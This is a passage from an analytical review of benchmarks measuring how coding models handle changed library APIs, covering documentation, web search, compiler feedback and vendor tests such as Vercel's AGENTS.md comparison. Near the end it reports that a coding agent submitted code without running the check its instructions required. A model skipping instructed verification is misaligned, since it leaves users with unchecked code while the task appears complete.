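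The categories also provide a check on one of the researchers' claims, namely that the errors come from confusion between versions rather than from made-up names. The results don't support this for every model. When GPT-4.1 had to identify evolving PyTorch functions, 29.3% of its answers were unknown, 10.1% were invalid and only 0.6% were anachronistic. Confusion between versions is more common for parameters, but even there, 27.0% of the parameters that GPT-4.1 listed in PyTorch signatures were unknown, compared with 11.5% that were anachronistic. (Some unknown parameters may be valid, since a Python function can accept arguments that its signature does not name.)

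### How SEUS combines the scores

The researchers summarise each model with the Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each version v, let S be the model's score on stable APIs and E its score on evolving ones. The harmonic mean of the two is

B = 2SE / (S + E)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so good results on stable APIs cannot hide bad results on evolving ones. A model that scores 92 and 50, for example, gets 64.8 rather than the ordinary average of 71. SEUS then subtracts two penalties:

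SEUS = average of [mean(B) − 0.5 × SD(E) − 0.5 × A]

Here SD(E) is the standard deviation of the evolving score across versions, and A is the percentage of anachronistic errors on evolving APIs. The outer average covers every combination of library and task.

GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on stable APIs and 86.4 on evolving ones, which gives

B = 2 × 92.0 × 86.4 / (92.0 + 86.4) ≈ 89.1

Its penalties are 2.0 points for instability and 1.0 for anachronisms, with the factor of 0.5 already applied. Subtracting them from 89.1 gives 86.1. The official score is 86.0 because the benchmark computes the harmonic mean separately for each version, library and task before averaging.

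| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |
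| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

The researchers tried 25 combinations of penalty weights, including zero for both, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The separate stable and evolving scores are therefore more informative than SEUS, which doesn't show whether a model improved on evolving APIs in particular or on everything.

### Testing the cutoff, reasoning and search

In LibEvoBench, scores on evolving APIs decline from the oldest releases to the newest, while scores on stable APIs barely change. The models' training cutoffs are an obvious possible explanation. To test this, the researchers grouped the releases into ten-month bins by their distance from each model's stated cutoff. They left out the Qwen models because their developer, Alibaba, does not publish a cutoff.

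For models whose cutoff falls within the benchmark's range of versions, the score on evolving APIs dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have stated cutoffs later than every version in the benchmark. They still did worse on evolving APIs than on stable ones, and the gap widened towards the newest releases.

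The researchers conclude that the amount of code that had accumulated for a version by the time of training matters, and that whether the release came before or after the cutoff does not. The results for the three newest models support the first claim. The second is too strong, because 8.3 of the 13.1 points come from releases after the cutoff. This is expected if the amount of accumulated code matters, since there is none for those releases.

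Some of the 4.8 points may also come from inaccurate stated cutoffs. The news knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, appears to end seven months before its stated cutoff. If its knowledge of code ends equally early, a release from those months would count as "before the cutoff" even though the model's training data contained very little about it.

The accumulation explanation is still an inference, because the researchers did not count the training examples for each version. Someone could test it on a model with public training data by checking whether the number of examples predicts the score better than the release date does. Until then, it is the best available explanation because it accounts for both the decline before the cutoff and the larger one after it.

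Perhaps the models knew the right answers and needed more time to work them out. To check, the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with extended reasoning for three models. The table shows the gap between stable and evolving APIs, in points, at the oldest and the newest release:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 → 24.8 | 5.2 → 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 → 20.2 | 5.5 → 17.8 |
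| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 → 11.5 | 4.7 → 10.9 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap by 0.6 to 3.1 points, but the gap widened across releases about as much as it did without reasoning. This makes sense if the main problem is missing knowledge. With reasoning, a model can rule out a poor candidate or guess a name from a library's conventions, but it can't reliably recover a parameter it never learned.

Looking up the parameter would be more effective. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items, with the library version in each prompt, and the model never searched. They take this as a sign that models don't detect when their API knowledge is out of date. But the instruction to output only the missing text may have discouraged searching. Each item was also a single gap in code, with no failing test to reveal a mistake. Testing whether the model can detect outdated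 knowledge would require a prompt that encourages searching.

### Is the gap structural?

LibEvoBench calls the gap between scores on stable and evolving APIs structural, meaning that it comes from how developers train models and not from a lack of capability or scale. Its best evidence is the results for the three sizes of Qwen3.5, which were trained on the same data, with the same mixture of API versions. The largest model did better than the smallest on both groups of APIs, scoring 14.2 points higher on evolving ones, but its gap was wider, at 11.3 points compared with 8.6.

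Results across model generations give the claim less support. The gap between scores on stable and evolving functions was 12.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 12.2 for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.6 for GPT-5.4. It shrank most in PyTorch, where GPT-5.1 identified 54.8% of evolving functions and GPT-5.4 identified 86.1%, while the score on stable functions rose only from 83.6% to 92.4%. If training on mixed versions imposed a fixed limit, the PyTorch gap could not have shrunk from almost 29 points to about 6 within one model family.

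The cause of the improvement is unclear. The benchmark's versions stayed the same while the public code that uses them grew, so later training data probably helped. OpenAI may also have changed the model or trained it on more documentation. GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is four months later than GPT-5.4's, but its gap is slightly larger, so a few more months of data don't always help.

One way to defend the researchers' view is to compare the points that models lose. GPT-4.1 lost 28.3 points on evolving APIs and 15.7 on stable ones, or 1.8 times as many. GPT-5.4 lost 13.6 and 8.0, or 1.7 times as many. The newer model makes fewer errors on both, but evolving APIs are at nearly the same relative disadvantage. The smaller number of errors matters more to someone who uses the model, but the nearly unchanged ratio is a reason to doubt that models have learned to distinguish between versions.

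The comparison between stable and evolving APIs also has a weakness, because the two groups of functions may differ in more than whether they changed. A stable function exists in every version covered, so people have had years to write about it, while many evolving functions are recent additions with few users. A model could do worse on evolving functions simply because they are rare, even if it never confused two versions. The newest releases also contain functions that the oldest ones did not, so part of the apparent decline may come from testing less familiar functions.

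The NumPy results are some evidence that familiarity matters. With a description in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly filled in 72.3% of calls to evolving NumPy functions and 65.9% of calls to stable ones. Qwen3.5 35B scored 56.0% and 47.6%. Both differences exceed the benchmark's margins of error. These results contradict the researchers' statement that models do worse on evolving APIs in every library and task, and suggest that changing an API doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model to use.

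The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Exact match rejects valid alternatives, which may be more common for evolving APIs because new functions often replace an older method that still works. Some answers that LibEvoBench labels invalid are probably valid alternatives, but nobody has run them to find out how many.

The experiment with version numbers also doesn't fully justify LibEvoBench's description of the models as "version-oblivious". In the PyTorch tests without reasoning, adding the version to the description changed accuracy on evolving APIs by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But these prompts ask only for the function's name, and many evolving functions kept their names while their parameters changed, so the version number wouldn't help with those functions. A fairer test would ask for parameters with and without the version, but LibEvoBench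 states the version in every prompt that asks for parameters.

Adding a description of the function raised scores by 10 to 20 points, a gain the researchers attribute to documentation. But the description also tells the model what the missing code should do, which often can't be inferred from the surrounding lines. After `model = torch.`, for example, a programmer might reasonably do several things. The gain therefore shows that models do better when they know what the code should do, but not how much they would gain from reading about a new API.

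The structural claim is partly right but too strong. More parameters did not close the gap in Qwen3.5, and reasoning barely reduced it. But newer models know the same set of changes far better than older ones did, as one would expect if the errors came mostly from a lack of examples. New training data can fix the errors for a particular release once enough people have written code for it. By then the maintainers have usually published another release that little code uses yet, so the model is again weakest on the version a new project would install.

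## What does a test without documentation, search or code execution leave out?

Closed-book tests exclude documentation, web search, and feedback from running or compiling the code, all of which programmers routinely use with a new release. GitChameleon 2.0, the benchmark with the Seaborn problem, allows the most direct comparison because it tests all three aids on the same problems.

### GitChameleon 2.0 without aids

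Misra and colleagues spent about 350 hours writing the benchmark's 328 Python problems, which cover 26 libraries for scientific computing, data science and web development. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, most of them from 2021 to 2023. Each problem depends on a documented change, most often to a function's arguments.

Every problem has a short visible test, which can give a model feedback, and a set of hidden tests, which determine the score. Zencoder, a coding agent built on GPT-4.1, wrote the hidden tests; it had access to the web and could run them. Misra and colleagues then confirmed that the reference answers passed.

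The leading models of mid-2025 solved about half of the problems closed-book. GPT-4.1 scored 48.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8%, GPT-4o 49.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0% and OpenAI's o1 51.2%. The standard error is 2.8 points, so these scores are practically tied. The conference version of the paper, from July 2026, adds closed-book scores for two newer models, 55.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 43.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its experiments with documentation, search and code execution all use models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may benefit more or less from these aids than the tested models did.

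Asking a model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) did not reliably help. It raised o3-mini from 44.5% to 50.9% but lowered o1 from 51.2% to 41.2% and GPT-4.1-nano from 33.8% to 11.9%. Writing out reasoning doesn't remove a model's knowledge of Python, so GPT-4.1-nano's drop probably reflects broken output as much as wrong APIs.

Models did best on changes in a function's behaviour, solving roughly 55% to 65% of problems, and worst on new features, solving 25% to 50%. RustEvo² found the opposite, with new functions easiest and behavioural changes hardest. One reason may be that GitChameleon's "new feature" category includes problems set in a version from before the feature existed, such as the PyTorch 1.9.0 problem, where `torch.special.log_ndtr` had not yet been added. To solve it, a model has to know that a function it has seen in training isn't available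 yet, which is harder than using a new function that the prompt describes.

### Documentation in the prompt

To test retrieval, Misra and colleagues collected 536 documents, between one and three for each problem. Their software selected the three documents closest in meaning to each problem and put them in the prompt. The table compares the results with closed-book scores. The last column shows scores for self-debugging, in which a model could try again after its answer failed and it saw an error message.

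| Model | Closed-book | With retrieved documentation | With self-debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 48.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8% | 37.8% | 67.7% |

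The paper's text calls GPT-4.1 the best model with retrieval, but its table puts Claude 4 Sonnet 0.9 points higher, at 59.4%. That difference is well within the margin of error. The tables give no closed-book score for Claude 4 Sonnet, so its gain from documentation is unknown.

The best model left over 40% of the problems unsolved even with access to the documentation, but the models often didn't receive the right documents. Misra and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they conclude that the benchmark is hard even with documentation. The reported recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found, is only about 50%. (The exact figure is doubtful, because the paper also reports that 41.9% of the retrieved documents were relevant, which would imply a recall of at least 62% if every search returned three.) The task was also easier than ordinary retrieval, since the collection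 contained only documents that somebody had chosen for one of the problems. A full set of manuals for 26 libraries would contain many more wrong documents to retrieve.

Small models generally benefited less from the documents. Retrieval improved GPT-4.1's score on seven of the ten most common libraries, GPT-4.1-mini's on five and GPT-4.1-nano's on three. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, gaining 17 points.

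### When documentation contradicts memory

Ashik and colleagues avoided retrieval errors in their study of 270 API updates by giving the models the right document. They were interested in context-memory conflict, where the text in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. A model trained on thousands of calls with an old parameter may keep writing it even though the documentation in the prompt lists a new one.

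In one condition of the study, the prompt contains only a short notice of the update, such as the instruction to replace `scipy.histogram` with `numpy.histogram`. In the other, it also contains the function's full documentation, with its signature, parameters and usage notes. Both conditions include the notice, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have found the right usage on their own.

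The eleven models are old and small. Ten are open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families, and the other is GPT-4o mini. Ashik and colleagues chose them because their training data ends before December 2023, when the updates begin. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform, but the differences between conditions and types of change are still informative.

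With only the notice, 74.64% of answers used the update at least in part, and 42.55% of those ran without an error. Full documentation raised these rates to 92.87% and 66.36%. The second rate leaves out answers that ignored the update, so the next table uses the paper's counts to give the approximate share of all answers that both used the update and ran without an error.

| Type of update | Notice only | Notice and documentation | With reasoning and self-reflection added |
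|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modified function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All updates | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Documentation helped most with deprecated functions, where the model has to switch to another function that it may already know. It helped least with modified functions, which usually keep their names and change only a parameter or two. This is what one would expect if the documentation conflicts with the model's memory, since the model is more likely to repeat the call it remembers when the function's name hasn't changed. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse on modified functions with the documentation, producing 87 working programs compared with 94 from the notice alone. The paper doesn't explain this small drop, but it suggests that adding text to the prompt can sometimes hurt performance.

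In self-reflection, the model checks its own answer before submitting it. The prompt asked it to verify that the old function was gone, that the replacement had all its required parameters, that it had invented no arguments, and that the code was valid Python. The model checked all this by reading the code, without running it. Together with step-by-step reasoning, self-reflection raised the average executable rate from 66.4% to 73.9%. Ashik and colleagues report this gain of 7.5 percentage points as an improvement of 11.33%, which is the relative increase. About 6 of the 7.5 points came from self-reflection. The four DeepSeek-R1 models account for almost 90% of the gain on new functions.

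Even with documentation, reasoning and self-reflection, 976 of the 2,970 answers failed. In 195 of them, the model hadn't used the update. Ashik and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to classify these failures, and it labelled 42.1% as leaving out what the notice required, 16.4% as using only the old API, and 12.3% as mixing old and new. In the other 781, the model had used the update but the program crashed. Of these, 26.6% failed because of wrong parameters, 16% because of false assumptions about what the function does, and 47.9% for reasons unrelated to the update.

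When asked for `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy introduced in version 2.0.0, GPT-4o mini instead called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. In another answer, it called SciPy's new integration function `cubature` with the rule `'genz-malek'`, which does not exist. Ashik and colleagues call this a hallucination, but SciPy has a rule named `genz-malik`, so it looks more like a spelling mistake.

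Judging by the error types, the conflict with memory seems less important than the study's framing suggests. Only about 6% of the remaining failures contained the old API, alone or mixed with the new one. The conflict probably causes more failures than that, since a model may also choose a wrong parameter because it remembers the old signature. But nearly 40% of the remaining failures were ordinary programming errors that no API documentation would fix. Larger models make fewer of these errors, so the conflict could account for a larger share of their failures, even if they fail less often overall.

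### Web search

Misra and colleagues tested web search with an agent built on smolagents, an open-source framework in which a model alternates between planning and using tools. The agent had one of three search tools: the search engine DuckDuckGo, the AI search service Perplexity, or a Gemini model connected to Google Search. In half of the conditions, it could also run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the required libraries.

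| Model | Search tool | Closed-book, no agent | Agent with search | Agent with search and sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DuckDuckGo | Not listed | 41.7% | 55.3% |
| | Perplexity | | 44.1% | 51.4% |
| | Gemini | | 40.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | DuckDuckGo | 45.1% | 46.0% | 49.8% |
| | Perplexity | | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| | Gemini | | 44.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | DuckDuckGo | 49.1% | 23.9% | 33.2% |
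| | Perplexity | | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| | Gemini | | 25.4% | 50.0% |

Search without a sandbox made almost no difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored 49.1% without any aid but only 23.9% to 33.5% with search.

With search, GPT-4o called the right functions about as often as it did without search, but its programs passed the hidden tests much less often. Its API hit rate was 43.2% to 46.5% with search and 46.5% without. If the search results had misled it, perhaps by showing it pages about the wrong version, it should have called the wrong functions more often.

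The agent framework is a more likely cause. GPT-4o also fell to 29.6% without search, when a prompt had it list and sort the problem's keywords before writing the code in a second round. Working in several steps seems to have damaged its answers, for example by changing the function's name or leaving out part of the starter code. A framework problem would also explain why adding a sandbox brought GPT-4o back to 50.0% with one of the search tools, since running the code exposes such mistakes.

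Still, the framework can't fully explain GPT-4o's loss, because Gemini 1.5 Pro used the same framework without any loss, and GPT-4o's score varied by almost 10 points depending on the search tool. Running GPT-4o in the same framework without the search tool would show how much the framework and the tool each contributed. Until somebody does this, the result is poor evidence that search harms a model's knowledge of APIs.

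Search can also fail because the web doesn't contain a clear answer about a particular version. In one problem, the coding agent Zencoder had to compute a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, with PyTorch 1.10. It could use another library only if PyTorch had no version of its own. PyTorch 1.10.0 did include the function, as `torch.special.i0`, but Zencoder searched repeatedly and couldn't confirm this. It then wrote the function from scratch, using an approximation that is off by about 0.6% at an input of 20, and failed the test. Running a single line of code in the right environment would have shown that the function existed, and SciPy's version would have been a safe alternative.

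An agent also has to decide to search, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched in LibEvoBench's PyTorch test. The evidence for web search is therefore the weakest of the three. None of these experiments shows a clear gain from search alone, but they used models from 2024 and tools that returned text of unknown quality, so a better agent might still benefit.

### Running the code

In the self-debugging experiment, Misra and colleagues let each model retry the problems it had failed closed-book, giving it the error message from the visible test and its own explanation of its answer. They describe the gains as roughly 10 to 20 points, which fits most of the large models, but the full range runs from 6.4 points for o1 to 33.9 for GPT-4.1-nano.

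After retries, GPT-4.1-nano scored 67.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 63.4%, although the smaller model had trailed by almost 15 points in the closed-book test. The smaller model had more failures to retry, and a retry could not make a correct answer wrong. But its result also suggests that much of the larger model's advantage was knowledge of facts and small corrections that an error message can supply.

The error messages helped most when the code used a name that an object or module lacked, which Python reports as an attribute error. According to the percentages in the paper's chart, these errors fell by 66%, compared with 50% for assertion errors, in which the code runs but fails a test. An attribute error message identifies the faulty name, while an assertion error message often shows only that the answer was wrong.

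Letting a model run its code doesn't necessarily lead it to use the current API. While GPT-4.1-nano's score doubled, its API hit rate rose only from 43.1% to 45.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 46.0% to 47.6%. Most of the repaired programs must either have already called the right function, perhaps with wrong arguments, or work without it. Either is fine for someone who needs working code, but less satisfactory for a maintainer who wants users to stop calling an old function.

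Some repairs also passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Before self-debugging, GPT-4.1 passed 49.1% of visible tests and solved 48.5% of problems as judged by the hidden tests. Afterwards, it reached 76.8% on the visible tests but only 63.4% on the hidden ones, so its hidden-test gain was roughly half its visible-test gain. The gap between visible and hidden results widened for every model in the comparison.

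Self-debugging also gives a model more feedback than a programmer usually gets from running her own code, because somebody has already written a test for the change in question.

The sandbox in the agent experiments is closer to ordinary work, since the agent has to decide what to run. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 7 to 14 points and GPT-4o's by 8 to 25. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained at most 5 points and lost 2 with Perplexity, although the paper's text describes a substantial increase for all models and search tools. The sandbox returns a program's standard output, so the agent may not see deprecation warnings.

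### Compiler feedback on new Rust APIs

In Python, a bad call raises an error only when it runs. Rust's compiler checks the function name and the number and types of arguments in every call before the program runs, so a changed API often produces an error message even in code that no test covers.

UpdatedAPI, the set of 30 Rust projects in *Generative Compilation*, measures how much these messages help 2026 models with APIs from after their cutoffs. The researchers had GPT-5.3 Codex design small command-line programs that depend on a recent change, and then checked by hand whether the projects were suitable. On average, a model has to write about six functions, and three tests check the result. Seven models attempted each project twice under three conditions:

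- The model writes the program once, without feedback.
- The compiler checks the finished program and returns its errors, and the model revises its code, for up to 15 rounds.
- The compiler also checks the program while the model is still writing it.

The researchers devised the last condition themselves. A compiler normally rejects any unfinished code, so their software closes the open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. If the compiler still finds an error, the model has usually made a mistake that no continuation could repair, so the model restarts with the error message in its prompt. After ten restarts, it finishes the program and receives ordinary feedback.

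This table shows the share of attempts that passed the tests:

| Model | No feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback during writing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 35.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 36.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.0% | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 26.7% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
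| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.0% | 48.3% | 41.7% |

Ordinary compiler feedback raised the average from 28% to 69%, a larger gain than any aid produced in the Python studies. Checking the code during writing added another 4 points on average. Each model made 60 attempts, so the 1.7-point difference for Claude Opus 4.8 is a single attempt, and checking during writing clearly helped only some of the weaker models. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

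The error messages help because they describe the API as well as the mistake. Of the errors the compiler found while the models were writing, 37.4% were type mismatches and 18.1% were calls with the wrong number of arguments. For such errors, Rust's compiler typically prints the expected and actual types or argument counts, so the model can read the new signature from the message without seeing the documentation.

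Some of the gain is unrelated to new APIs, however. Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long, and models often break them. In one UpdatedAPI attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that created a temporary certificate object and kept a reference to it after the object no longer existed. The compiler reported the error, and the model fixed it by storing the object in a named variable. It could have made the same mistake with a library it knew well.

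The same paper includes a rough control for this. In a second set of tasks, the models translated difficult C programs into Rust using interfaces supplied in the prompt, so they had no changed API to discover. Compiler feedback on their code raised their average score from about 25% to 50%. That gain of about 25 points is smaller than the 41 points on UpdatedAPI, but large enough to suggest that general help with Rust accounts for a good part of the UpdatedAPI gain. The two sets differ in difficulty, so one can't simply subtract one gain from the other.

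When Claude Opus 4.8 received compiler feedback while writing, every program it submitted for UpdatedAPI compiled, but 13.3% still failed the tests. A compiler can detect that a parameter's type has changed, but not that a function with the same signature now returns its results in a different order, or that the model misunderstood the task.

### Having the aids and using them

Access to these aids doesn't guarantee that an agent will benefit from them. Misra and colleagues also tested commercial and open-source coding assistants, all with access to the internet and a terminal. With the full problem statement, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% in the assistant Cline and 55.5% in Goose. The same model had scored 58.5% when given retrieved documents and 63.4% when given the error message from a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.8% in Claude Code, the same as its closed-book score.

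These comparisons aren't entirely fair to the assistants, because they had no test for the relevant change, and a terminal only helps if the right library version is installed. But the results fit the other evidence that models did better when someone else chose the information. In a run with another agent, mini-SWE-agent, the model had to decode a byte string with version 3.0.0 of LightGBM, a machine-learning library. It called `lightgbm.compat.decode()`, which doesn't exist in that version, instead of `decode_string()`. Running the function once in the correct environment would have caused an error. The agent's instructions told it to check each answer before moving on, but it submitted the code anyway.

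The three aids also fix different problems. Documentation is the most direct remedy for a missing name or parameter, if the model gets the right page, but it is less reliable when a small detail of a familiar function has changed. Search helps find the right page, but these tests have not yet shown a separate benefit from it. Execution and compilation catch calls that the installed version rejects, even when the model would not otherwise have checked them. They do little about changes in behaviour that no test covers, or about deprecated calls that still run, unless the agent turns warnings into errors and looks up whatever fails.

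A closed-book score therefore underestimates what a model can do with a new API when it has documentation and tools, and on UpdatedAPI it did so by half or more. A closed-book test mostly penalises models for lacking information that a document or a compiler could supply. It does not measure whether a model notices that it needs that information, and the assistants' results suggest that the models of 2025 often did not.

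## What do tests on vendor frameworks and cloud SDKs show?

If an agent doesn't look for documentation by itself, the vendor can try to provide it by shipping documentation with the software, running servers that agents can query, or publishing instructions for agents to read. Vendors test models on their own products partly to find out which of these works. They also have a commercial reason, because a customer whose agent writes code for an outdated version of the SDK may well blame the vendor. Supabase (2026), which sells hosted databases, said when it published its benchmark that agents are becoming one of the main ways people build on its platform.

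*Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini models are trained without information about themselves. A new Gemini model may therefore write a program that calls an old Gemini model through an outdated SDK. Google's developer documentation lists both mistakes and names `google-generativeai` as the old Python package and `google-genai` as the current one.

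Cloud SDKs are especially hard for language models. AWS and Azure, the cloud platforms of Amazon and Microsoft, offer services ranging from file storage to automated phone calls, and each service has its own operations and parameters. The SDKs also change often. A 2024 study of them used version 1.34.108 of boto3, Amazon's SDK for Python, which was the 108th small update since 1.34.0. Companies keep most of their cloud code private, so for many operations models have hardly any public code to learn from.

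### Common and rare operations in AWS and Azure

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which used this boto3 version, measured how much the amount of public code matters. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon Web Services, so this is a vendor's study, though it includes a rival's SDK.

CloudAPIBench is a benchmark of 622 short Python tasks. Each task supplies the imports, a client object for the service and a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group" (IAM is the AWS service that manages access). The model has to write the call that comes next, in this case `add_user_to_group` and its arguments. A grading program builds a dummy function with the real operation's parameters and tries the model's call on it. The call passes if it has the right name, includes the required arguments and adds none that the operation doesn't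 accept. The program never sends a request to the cloud, so a call with a wrong value in the right argument still passes.

For each operation, the researchers counted how often its name appears in AWS or Azure code in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. This table shows the share of valid calls:

| Model | Common (over 100 uses) | Medium (11 to 100) | Rare (0 to 10) |
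|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o scored 90.2% and StarCoder2-3B 31.4% on HumanEval, a test of small self-contained Python functions, but the two models were only nine points apart on common cloud operations. A small model can apparently memorise calls that appeared hundreds of times in its training data, even if it writes other code poorly.

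These models are old, but the pattern is more direct evidence that models know an API better when more code uses it, which LibEvoBench could only infer. StarCoder2's training data included The Stack v2, so for that model the counts describe code it was trained on. The counts are somewhat noisy because they rely on matching names, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The study also doesn't separate operations that are rare because Amazon has just released them from those that are rare because few customers need them.

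GPT-4o used a function that doesn't exist in 53% of its failed calls to rare operations. It used the right function with wrong arguments in 34%, and a real function that does something else in the remaining 13%.

### Retrieving documentation only when the model needs it

Jain and colleagues then tested how much documentation a model needs, always giving StarCoder2-3B documentation for the right operation but varying the amount. The average share of valid calls rose from 41.8% to 52.7% when the prompt contained only the operation's name, and to 86.8% when they added a list of the required and optional arguments. Full documentation took 13 times as many tokens and raised the score by only two more points, to 88.8%.

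To study retrieval errors, the researchers built a retriever whose accuracy they could control, and in their main comparison they set it to 50%. This is roughly as good as the retrieval in GitChameleon 2.0, which found about half of the relevant documents. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Documentation | Common | Medium | Rare | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
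| In every prompt | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Only when needed | 94.1% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Including documentation in every prompt helped with rare operations but lowered GPT-4o's score on common ones by 39 points. With documentation, all of GPT-4o's scores were close to 50%, which is how often the prompt included the right document. GPT-4o seems to have followed the document even when it described a different operation and the model could have written the correct call without it. The other models' scores on common operations fell less, with StarCoder2-15B's, for example, falling from 88.8% to 69.8%. Documentation lowered StarCoder2-3B's score on these operations unless retrieval found the right document more than 80% of the time.

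The last row shows their proposal, which retrieves documentation selectively:

1. The model writes the call without documentation.
2. A program checks whether the function name exists in an index of all the operations.
3. It also finds the lowest probability that the model gave to any token of that name.
4. If the name doesn't exist or the probability is below 0.8, the program adds documentation and the model tries again. Otherwise the first call stands.

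With this method, GPT-4o received documentation for 3.4% of the common operations and 50.6% of the rare ones. It kept its score on common operations and gained almost 17 points on rare ones.

The method works if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong, which is a fair assumption for rare operations but less so for ones that have changed. GPT-4o-mini's Seaborn call would probably pass both checks, because `violinplot` exists and years of published code make the name easy to predict. The mistake is in the parameter `bw`, and neither check covers parameters.

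### Vercel's test of Next.js 16

The best-known vendor test concerns when coding agents choose to read documentation. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published by the hosting company Vercel on 27 January 2026, Jude Gao compared two ways of giving agents the documentation for version 16 of Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites.

One is a skill, a package of instructions, documentation and sometimes tools that an agent can load when it decides it needs them. The other is AGENTS.md, a text file in the project's main folder that many agents load at the start and keep in context throughout. Gao put an 8 KB index into this file, listing the paths of the documentation files for the installed version so the agent could open whichever it needed. The file also included the instruction "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning".

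| Configuration | Builds | Passes lint (automatic code checks) | Passes tests | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill available | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. Given an instruction to explore the project and then use the skill, it did so more than 95% of the time.

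Vercel doesn't state the number of tasks, the model or the number of attempts, and mentions only "retries to rule out model variance". All the percentages match a suite of 19 tasks, of which the agent would have passed 10, 10, 15 and 19. The improvement from 10 to 19 is unlikely to be luck. Nine tasks changed from fail to pass and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all nine would go the same way about once in 256 times. The improvement from 15 to 19 is much weaker evidence, since four changes would all go the same way about once in eight times. So the test gives good evidence that the index helped, but the claim that the index beats a skill the agent actually uses is based on four tasks. Vercel's suggestion that an unused skill may distract the agent is based on one task.

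Vercel's main explanation for the index's success is only partly right. Vercel says the agent no longer has to decide whether to look something up, but an agent with an index still has to open the files. Also, when told to use the skill, the agent did so almost every time, so failure to use it can't account for much of the remaining 21-point gap.

The wording of the instructions may account for more. When Vercel wrote "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In a task on the new `'use cache'` directive, for example, it wrote the page correctly but forgot a necessary change to the configuration file. An agent told to explore the project first made both changes. The AGENTS.md condition changed both the index and the wording of the instruction. Using the same instruction in every condition would have separated their effects.

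Vercel had also revised the suite before the final comparison. An earlier version had 50 tasks, according to Blackbox AI's *Next.js AI Model Performance Evaluations*. Vercel found that its initial suite had ambiguous prompts, tests that checked implementation details, and too many APIs that models already knew. It removed leaked answers and contradictions, rewrote tests to check behaviour, and added tasks on Next.js 16 APIs that it believed were missing from the training data. These corrections were sensible, but the agent still passed 53% of the revised tasks without documentation, so many of those must have been solvable with older knowledge or a good guess.

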